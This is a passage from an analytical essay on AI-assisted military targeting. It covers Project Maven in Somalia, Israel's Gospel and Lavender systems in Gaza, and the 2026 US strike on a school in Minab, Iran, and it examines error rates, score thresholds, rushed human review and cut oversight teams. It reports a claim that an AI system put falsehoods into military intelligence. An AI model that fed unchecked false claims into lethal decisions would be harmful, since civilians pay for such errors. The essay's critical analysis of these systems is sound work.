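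US drone strikes in Somalia became more frequent before Maven's software arrived. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) reports Amnesty International's count of 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years together. The increase began in April, so that is about 3.8 strikes a month. In 2018, the first full year after Maven's arrival, there were 47, or 3.9 a month. There were then 24 in the first two months of 2019. The software had presumably improved by then, so it could have contributed to the 2019 increase, but it can't explain the one in 2017.

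Those dates also make the comparison in the table harder to interpret. The "before" period includes more than a year under the old rules and about eight months under the new ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the new rules. Starting the comparison in April 2017 would be fairer, but it would leave only a few months without Maven.

A single event near the date that divides the two periods could also change the result. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes a drone strike on the village of Illimey in early December 2017 that allegedly killed five civilians. If Airwars counted those deaths, moving them from the later period to the earlier one would reduce the threefold rise to 2.5 times, and moving them the other way would increase it to 4.2 times.

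The counts are in dispute. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia in early 2020, while Airwars put the toll since 2007 at between 71 and 139. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), the command said that al-Shabaab, the insurgent group it was fighting, coerced local people into making false claims. The 2026 analysis gives a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, so Airwars must have added cases since 2020 or counted them differently. The command's figure of two is still hard to believe, but the size of the increase is less certain than it looks in the table.

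The later drop in attacks also fits a change of policy better than a change of software. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 attacks in Trump's first term and 51 in four years under President Joe Biden, when Maven was spreading through the armed forces. Rules could also account for some of the deaths per strike. A Pentagon investigation of a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child found that the operators had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023).

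Maven may still have contributed to the increase in strikes. The number of strikes depends on how many candidate targets the staff find and what share of them the rules allow the force to hit. If software doubles the candidates and looser rules double the share, strikes quadruple, and there is no clear way to divide the increase between the two. Faster targeting was one of Maven's goals, so more strikes would be expected if it succeeded. In Inside Story, a reviewer of Manson's book similarly argues that policy choices and AI are not separate, because people choose the software's settings. For Somalia, though, the evidence that the rules mattered is much stronger than the evidence that Maven did.

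### The case that Maven makes strikes more accurate

Supporters argue that a staff with better information hits fewer of the wrong people. Software can process more video than analysts can watch, and may detect a civilian or a friendly soldier they overlooked. Digital requests also avoid some of the errors people make when copying by hand. After a Scarlet Dragon exercise, Kurilla credited the workflow tools with making targeting teams faster and more precise. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

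The public evidence is mostly anecdotes and claims about what would have happened. In Somalia, the software did detect a person in the bushes whom people had missed. Kraus also reports an argument about a drone strike that killed 10 civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. Maven had no part in that strike, but a member of its team wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. That may be right, but the algorithms would have had to recognise the civilians, and the operators would have had to act on the warning. At Barisha, Maven detected people whom nobody had noticed, and this led to an attack on them.

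Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he claimed. But the first models in Somalia were wrong more often than they were right, and Patriot's software had mislabelled the Tornado in 2003. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives without saying how. Kraus finds that too dismissive because there are obvious ways AI could save lives, but he thinks its net effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

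Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. In the available data, however, the looser rules would have hidden a modest reduction. A better test would compare how often strikes made with and without Maven hit the wrong people in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Only the Pentagon could run that test, since it knows which strikes used the software.

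## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza, from 2023

After Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) bombed Gaza using two target-recommendation systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. An analyst using American targeting software can often look at the object it marks, such as a vehicle, but a Lavender score is harder to check because it is an inference about someone's allegiance, drawn from records of phones, contacts and movements.

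### How the two systems find targets

The Washington Post reported on both systems in December 2024. Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search a shared store of intelligence known as "the pool". One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

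Human Rights Watch (2024), citing press reports, adds that Gospel's targets included the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that Israel attacked to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. People must have chosen "power targets" as a category, because an algorithm could not infer from satellite images that shocking civilians was a military aim.

Lavender appears to use a technique called positive-unlabeled learning. Analysts supply examples of known or suspected militants. The software looks for characteristics they share and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those examples. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target. The software never receives a confirmed list of non-militants, so it has no clear examples of an innocent person with suspicious contacts. Human Rights Watch draws this description from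 a 2023 talk by a data-science chief at Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence corps, and notes that he may have been describing a closely related tool.

Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people who have fled their homes do this too. Such frequent changes were unusual in peacetime but became common once the bombing started.

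### The analyst's work before and after

Israeli intelligence used to build its bank of targets slowly. According to the Post, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target.

The rules for bombing a person at home were stricter still, and in practice allowed it only for senior commanders. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the investigation that revealed the system, describes a procedure called "incrimination". An officer cross-checked the evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas, found his address and contact details, and established when he was at home. Staff could work through each case because the list had a few dozen people on it.

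Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 in a day. He was comparing a normal year with a day in the war of May 2021, and he was counting proposed targets, not strikes. In the 11 days of that war, the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets, or about 41 a day, which is still an enormous increase.

After 7 October the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who most of them were. According to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's identifications about two weeks into the war and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software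 had marked somebody.

For junior targets, the remaining identity check was to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. An officer could do this by listening to the person's voice. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The voice check could not catch what B. considered the most common mistake, a militant giving his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An estimate of civilian harm still followed the identity check.

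A lack of time does not fully explain why the check was so short. B. did dozens a day, and even 60 would have taken him only 20 minutes. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If each had worked 12 hours a day on nothing else, they could have spent half an hour on each of 37,000 people in a little over five days. They had other work, and a full incrimination took much longer than half an hour. Still, somebody seems to have decided that a longer check was not worth the effort. Another of the magazine's sources defended that decision, saying that one doesn't want to spend manpower and time on a junior militant.

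### The figures in the +972 report

Six intelligence officers spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Four of them said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. They also said the army knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

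The 10 per cent error rate probably did not hold for the longest list, of 37,000 people, because it would mean that about 33,300 of them were militants. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that before the war the United States and Israel put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the other group Lavender covered, would account for some of the difference. Even so, the software would have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza. More likely, the list had a higher error rate or the army used a broader definition of a militant.

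Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first weeks. B. recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which made attacks very difficult, before rising again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for each of a few senior commanders. An American general who had helped run the campaign against Islamic State said the limit in that campaign was typically zero for a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

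These limits could account for far more civilian deaths than misidentification. Suppose 10 strikes each kill one marked man and 15 civilians, and one of the marked men is not a militant. The strikes kill 151 civilians, 16 of them in the mistaken strike. Perfect identification would have prevented those 16 deaths but not the other 135. Not every actual strike killed as many civilians as the limit allowed, but better software could not have prevented the deaths the army had agreed to accept.

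The Guardian had advance access to the same six accounts, so its report does not independently confirm them. The sources also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said Lavender's lists were approved about two weeks into the war and its names were used most widely a few weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

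### The military's denial

The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the database was not a list of people eligible for attack.

The IDF (2024) published a fuller account that June and updated it in October 2026. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst must identify every target after independently examining the evidence, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Other specialists then advise, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The military also says that it weighs the expected civilian harm for each strike separately, which contradicts the testimony about fixed allowances.

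The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is hard to accept. In the 2023 talk, the Unit 8200 officer described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The military had also sounded much more enthusiastic about automation before the Lavender report. In December 2023, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters rapidly while reducing civilian casualties. By then Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

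In a statement quoted by the Northeast Herald, the IDF said the goal for Gospel is "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. High agreement could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped disagreeing with it. To find out which, someone has to check a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation first.

The military mostly described what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did in a few weeks of the war, so both accounts may be accurate. The military's account does not include review times or the number of recommendations analysts rejected.

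### What the Washington Post found about reviews

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and their accounts support parts of both versions. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the military reduced the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

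One of these people thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work". The length of the review evidently varied by unit and week, and B.'s 20 seconds may have been normal in his operations room but not in others.

The same investigation describes a shortcut for estimating civilian harm. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one unit estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

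The software could have badly undercounted the people in a district. According to Human Rights Watch, Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war, for some 2.3 million residents. If the software counted each phone as one person, a full district with every phone switched on would have shown as about 45 per cent occupied. If half the phones were dead for lack of electricity, that figure would have fallen to 23 per cent, low enough for a green light. The software may have corrected for this, but the soldier who described it said that it did not account for dead phones or children without phones. He thought that telephoning residents, as the military might have done without AI, would have been slower but more accurate.

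### How a lower threshold changes the list

Officers could lengthen Lavender's list without changing the software, by lowering the score at which someone became a possible target. The numbers below are invented. They assume that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are militants and that the software ranks people fairly well.

| Lowest score on the list | Militants listed | Other people listed | Total | Share wrong | Share wrong among names just added |
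|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10% | n/a |
| 80 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 25% | 50% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 25,000 | 52,000 | 48% | 85% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 makes the list 2.6 times as long but puts 12.5 times as many non-militants on it. If the score is reasonably accurate, most militants are already near the top, so each reduction in the threshold adds fewer of them. Non-militants outnumber militants by about 76 to one, so even a small error rate adds many wrong names. At a threshold of 70, the software wrongly lists only 1.1 per cent of non-militants, but those people make up almost half the list.

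A commander who tested the list at a threshold of 90 could go on quoting a 10 per cent error rate after the threshold was lowered and the rate was no longer true. Each time officers lower the threshold, they need to check a new sample, preferably from the names just added. B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets his unit attacked at a lower threshold, because superiors were shouting for more. The magazine describes only one accuracy check, done before the army approved the lists.

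Broadening the definition of a militant makes the list longer and may even improve its reported accuracy. B. said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence personnel. If the army counts a police officer as an operative, marking him is no longer an error in its statistics. To interpret a figure such as "90 per cent accurate", the public would need to know what the checkers had counted as correct.

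### The dispute inside Unit 8200

Israeli intelligence officers had argued about these tools for years before the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, had written a book in which he called people a "human bottleneck" in producing targets. He predicted that technology could replace 80 per cent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. The Post reports that under Sariel the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023 engineers and technologists made up 60 per cent of its staff, twice the share of a decade earlier.

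Critics in the unit doubted both the software's recommendations and the staff's ability to judge them. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang. Another audit found one language tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. An analyst with good Arabic might notice the difference, but a reviewer who depends on the software's translation is unlikely to. The unit was reducing the expertise its reviewers needed, which is a version of the problem Bainbridge described in factories.

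An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. A former official was not sure whether even the person preparing a report always knew. Labelling the source would have taken almost no effort, and commanders could then have asked for extra checks where they mattered.

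Two former senior commanders also blamed the focus on AI for Israel's failure to foresee the attack of 7 October. They said that junior analysts could once take warnings straight to the top, but that this culture had faded. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plan for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. This failure of access could also have happened in a unit without AI.

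Supporters of the change also had a reasonable case. The unit was intercepting far more messages than people could read, and Blaise Misztal, an American policy analyst whom Israeli intelligence briefed in 2021, argued that finding enemy capabilities faster would shorten wars and reduce casualties. He recalled that the military had stressed how rigorously it checked recommendations. The military later relaxed those checks when they were most needed.

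### Who made the judgement

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how American cadets use machine advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They cite the Post's investigation, which supports the second claim much better than the first. The Post found reviews lasting hours, but also units that checked only the target's sex.

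The best evidence for their view is how much targeting changed when people set different rules. Military leaders put junior members on the list before they approved Lavender's wide use. Officers lowered the score when they ran short of targets, and B.'s unit found it hard to attack when the limit on civilian deaths fell to five. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong it was "because human beings have the wrong rules". International law and AI experts who spoke to +972 Magazine also attributed the deaths to human decisions.

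However, a commander who sets the threshold at 80 decides how long the list will be and accepts some rate of error, without considering whether a particular man is a militant or has borrowed a militant's phone. An analyst used to consider that, but according to the officers, nobody did so for many junior targets after the change, and the software's answer was used instead.

Some choices that shaped the systems' recommendations may never have reached a commander either. A source who worked with Lavender's data team said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the software on data about civil defence workers. Because the number of attacks had fallen, another officer decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets entered their homes. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

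The public evidence suggests that people in the chain of command made the important choices, but one was to stop judging most junior targets individually. The term "automation bias" poorly describes an officer who has permission not to look further. It may better describe the commanders, if they kept trusting a 10 per cent error rate after the threshold and the definition had changed. The software also made their policy practical. Without it, the military would have needed another way to find thousands of junior members, and might have attacked fewer people or used cruder criteria.

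### Later findings and the missing records

Most of the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from journalists and researchers rather than courts. South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after the attack, and described how faulty data or flawed algorithms could mislead target selection. Sylvia (2025) concluded that the military was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reached a similar conclusion in 2024, but warned that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

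In the 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss a paper arguing that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. Soldiers also described the army's methods in *Naza*, a documentary that won a special jury prize at Venice that year. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, conducted the original interviews for the Lavender investigation, so the film is not fully independent of that investigation.

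The military could settle much of the dispute with records it should already have. These would cover Lavender's threshold on each day, who changed it and what error rate they expected. They would also cover how long each reviewer spent, what he opened and how often he rejected a name. If written orders allowed reviewers to check only the target's sex, commanders chose to do without human judgement. But if reviewers approved names within seconds when their orders required a full examination, they were deferring to the software against instructions, and the case that it displaced their judgement becomes much stronger.

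Checking who was killed would be harder. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a strongly anti-Israeli report on the Turkish state broadcaster's news site, summarises a 2026 investigation by +972 Magazine. By its account, when the military killed someone an algorithm had marked, it recorded that person as a "terrorist", and it had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026. If that is right, investigators cannot use those records to find the software's mistakes, because every marked person who died is counted as correctly identified. They would have to establish independently who the dead were, starting with a random sample of strikes.

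## The United States campaign against Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System from the first day. The campaign was far larger than the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps had developed its methods. In Gaza, software had proposed people as targets because of their phones and contacts, whereas American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, because the military still had the site on file as a base.

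### What Maven did, and who says so

Central Command has confirmed using "a variety of AI tools" against Iran but has not named them. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the history of Maven, told Hendrix that her reporting had identified Maven as one of them. Maven was running image recognition and language models, which are programs that read and write text. One of the language models was Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

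A month into the war, the American military had more than 25,000 Maven accounts in use, Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. AI was helping staff choose targets and pair each with a suitable weapon.

In a television interview, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave figures for how much time he claimed this saved. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike gave their own figures anonymously in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

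| Who made the claim | Before | In the Iran campaign | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command | Days or hours | Sometimes seconds | Processes that AI helps with |
| Officials involved in the inquiry | Hours | Several minutes | Much of the work on lists of proposed targets |
| Palantir's Sankar | 50 to 100 people, six months, about 1,000 targets in 2003 | One person, two weeks, twice as many targets | Planning |
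| Manson | About 1,000 targets a day | About 5,000 a day | What Maven could process without and with language models |

Sankar, whose company sells the system, makes the most dramatic claim. His figures imply that planning a target took 1,300 to 2,600 times less labour than in 2003. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have had about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets. One person could not have done the work of the analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders who normally handle a target, so he must have been counting only part of the process. The officials' estimate of hours reduced to minutes is more believable. They were describing an inquiry into a disaster, so they had no obvious reason to overstate the software's benefits.

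Central Command announced that it had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the administration's total had reached 11,000 by the 32nd day. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the total at more than 13,000, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026). These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct, and Manson cautions that AI does not account for all of the first day's 1,000.

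Her own figures for language models, which GZERO Media reported in May, describe processing capacity. Processing a target could mean anything from summarising a file to preparing a complete proposal, and staff may reject many proposals. The number of strikes on the first day did not exceed the number of targets Maven could reportedly process before it had language models. The strike count alone therefore does not show that the campaign needed the models, though they may have let planners consider more candidates or finish sooner.

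The larger capacity could leave reviewers less time for each target. Suppose 20 people, the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, each work a 12-hour shift and divide 5,000 targets among themselves. They would have about 2.9 minutes per target if they did nothing else. With 1,000 targets, they would have a little over 14 minutes. Central Command may have had many more reviewers, and some targets need more time than others.

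After the first day, American forces struck an average of about 330 targets a day for the rest of the first month. The same 20 people could have spent around 45 minutes reviewing each one, so the overall pace of the campaign didn't require reviews lasting only seconds or a few minutes. The pressure to review quickly was greatest for the first day's target list, when the military wanted to hit as much as possible before Iran could respond.

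### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on Saturday, 28 February, a school day in Iran. They destroyed a two-storey building next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. The Los Angeles Times reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and calls it the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

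Early death counts varied. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said the strike had killed 150 students, according to Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported other Iranian figures, ranging from 168 to 180 deaths, and noted that nobody had confirmed them independently.

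The most detailed count comes from the prosecutor in Minab, whose figures from early April appear in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). He listed 156 dead: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. He is an Iranian official, but his total is lower than many earlier claims, and his count of students is close to Bloomberg's count of children. Many news stories called the place a girls' school, which was probably incomplete, since the students on his list were 73 boys and 47 girls.

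Accounts of the timing differ too. A munitions specialist who studied images for Reuters thought that several missiles or bombs had hit the school and the compound simultaneously or nearly so. A photo caption published by Fox News mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the strikes were that far apart, investigators would need to establish whether anyone examined the result of the first before the second.

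Responsibility for the attack was clearer than the administration's statements suggested. Within days, military investigators thought American forces had probably carried it out. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described the preliminary finding on 11 March as an American "targeting error". Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Donald Trump had suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

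Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command. The Pentagon has not published the result. Most of what the public knows about it comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's own investigation in September. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they did not confirm it independently.

### How the site stayed on the target list

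The school stood on land that had once been part of the military compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a public website. Google Maps labelled it as a school, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur.

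An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. The main database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. But pictures of that age would date from around 2019, when the school's walls and play markings were already visible from space. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed a school that nobody recognised. A rule requiring recent imagery would fix the first problem, but the second would require an analyst to look carefully at the pictures.

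In late February, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. According to the officials, Maven came after the initial intelligence and before the later stages of review.

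Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to warn them if intelligence was stale or inconsistent. The officials did not know why. Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract.

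### Data, software, review and orders

The database entry was wrong before Maven had anything to do with the target. According to public accounts, people, not an algorithm, had misclassified the building as a base. The 24ur article also says that Bloomberg did not find that AI had selected the school by itself and ordered the strike. It is unclear what "emerged" means in the officials' account. Maven's software may have moved the site up the list, or planners may have chosen it from the map because they wanted to hit the Guard's navy.

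The inquiry found that staff relied too heavily on AI, if the officials described it accurately. The staff appear to have treated the lack of a warning as evidence that the information was sound, which is an omission error caused by automation bias. Suppose that one in 100 entries on a target list is out of date, and that staff believe the software flags nine out of ten such entries. If 1,000 targets come through with no warnings, the staff will expect about one outdated entry among them. But if the software never checks for outdated entries, there will be about ten.

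Similarly, nobody had taught Patriot crews in 2003 that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile. Central Command staff believed they had a safeguard that Palantir says it never promised. The Pentagon had made Maven central to its operations within about a year, and several former senior officers worked for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. Their job was to keep the software running, but somebody should also have told users which errors it did not check for.

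Human review also failed, even though several people normally handle each target. A military lawyer considering whether a Revolutionary Guard base is a lawful target will probably conclude that it is, and a weapons planner will choose a missile that can destroy it. Neither would have caught the error without a second source, such as a recent photograph, a public map or the analyst's note from 2019.

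The orders made such a check less likely. Commanders wanted to move fast because they hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. But the school had stood in the same place for years, unlike a mobile missile launcher, which may move before staff finish checking it. Staff could have checked the site long before the war, or planners could have held back targets with old imagery until the second day. Delay would have carried some risk for American forces, though delaying the strike on one building on a naval compound probably wouldn't have added much.

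Of these failures, not checking the site a second time seems the most serious. Any database covering thousands of buildings will contain outdated entries, and a force that uses one to plan bombing has to expect them. Even if only one entry in 1,000 were wrong, the first day's list would on average have contained one mistaken target. The officials described an accumulation of small decisions and missed opportunities, with no single catastrophic one.

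Their account calls for some caution because they spoke anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share. A command investigating its own strike may also find it convenient to blame political orders, staff cuts or a contractor's software. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that military leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review that would help explain the attack. Yet in September, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Unless somebody ordered the review over the summer, the investigators may have reached their conclusions without it.

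After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is a promising use of software, because a program can compare thousands of entries with newer information without the lapses in attention that people have. The functions would have caught the Minab error only if they had had access to the 2019 note or to newer pictures. Staff now have more reason to expect a warning when there is a problem with a target, so they need to know how many errors the functions miss.

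In a report on 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, but did not settle Maven's part in it. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party in the conflict that had committed war crimes, but did not address how American staff had checked the target. The dates of the satellite images support the mission's finding on verification, though criminal responsibility would be for a court to decide.

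### Fewer people to check for civilians

After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. These teams mapped the civilian surroundings of possible targets, estimated who might be present and suggested ways to attack that were less dangerous to civilians. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Hegseth had cut the teams' staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

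No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the teams out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. So the campaign lost a check added because of an earlier mistake, while software was increasing the number of targets.

The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school. A specialist who mapped the neighbourhood from recent images would very likely have noticed the playground, but one who relied on the main database might not have. Team size also matters because, if each review took an hour, ten people working 12 hours a day would need just over eight days to cover 1,000 targets, and one person would need 83. Even the old team would have had to focus on targets near homes, schools and hospitals, and it would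 have needed an accurate map to identify them.

Members of Congress have linked the cuts to a broader policy. According to DeCamp, the Republican representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth in September, also accusing him of removing the most senior military lawyers and trying to repeal civilian-protection requirements. These political accusations do not show that different lawyers would have stopped the strike.

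Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, told Congress that the command was working to improve its protection of civilians, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Oversight of the software

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which teaches staff about responsible use of AI, was also short of people. KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts in the division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, the month the war began. The review found that it was unlikely to fill the rest.

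The reviewers surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects; the ten included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the Pentagon's six guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the software once it was in service. At Minab, such monitoring might have revealed faults in Maven's output and users' mistaken beliefs about what it would do.

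The review covered only ten projects, too few to describe the whole department, and some were still at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the guidelines came from a memo and were not formal instructions. The Pentagon had told its staff in January that it would become an "AI-first" force, so teams short of time had clearer orders to adopt the software than to monitor it.

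Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for independent investigations of two possible AI failures. One was Minab. In the other, American forces aborted an interdiction operation after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that allegedly contained falsehoods from an AI system. The senators relied on public reports, and the material they released did not establish either failure.

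At Minab, the true information the analyst wrote down in 2019 never reached the people choosing targets, but in the Pacific case, if the report is accurate, people acted on false text from a machine. A program that writes and distributes reports faster than analysts can read them would make it more common for people to act on false text. The errors would be especially hard to spot if readers could not tell whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, as with some Israeli intelligence reports.

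The senators wanted standards to ensure that no distributed intelligence contains AI-generated errors. Nobody can guarantee that, any more than an intelligence service can guarantee that its analysts are always right. A more practical rule would have a named person compare each important claim with its original source before the report could support an attack. The check would take away some of the speed that makes the software attractive, but only for reports where a mistake could kill someone.

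### The September hearing and the military's position

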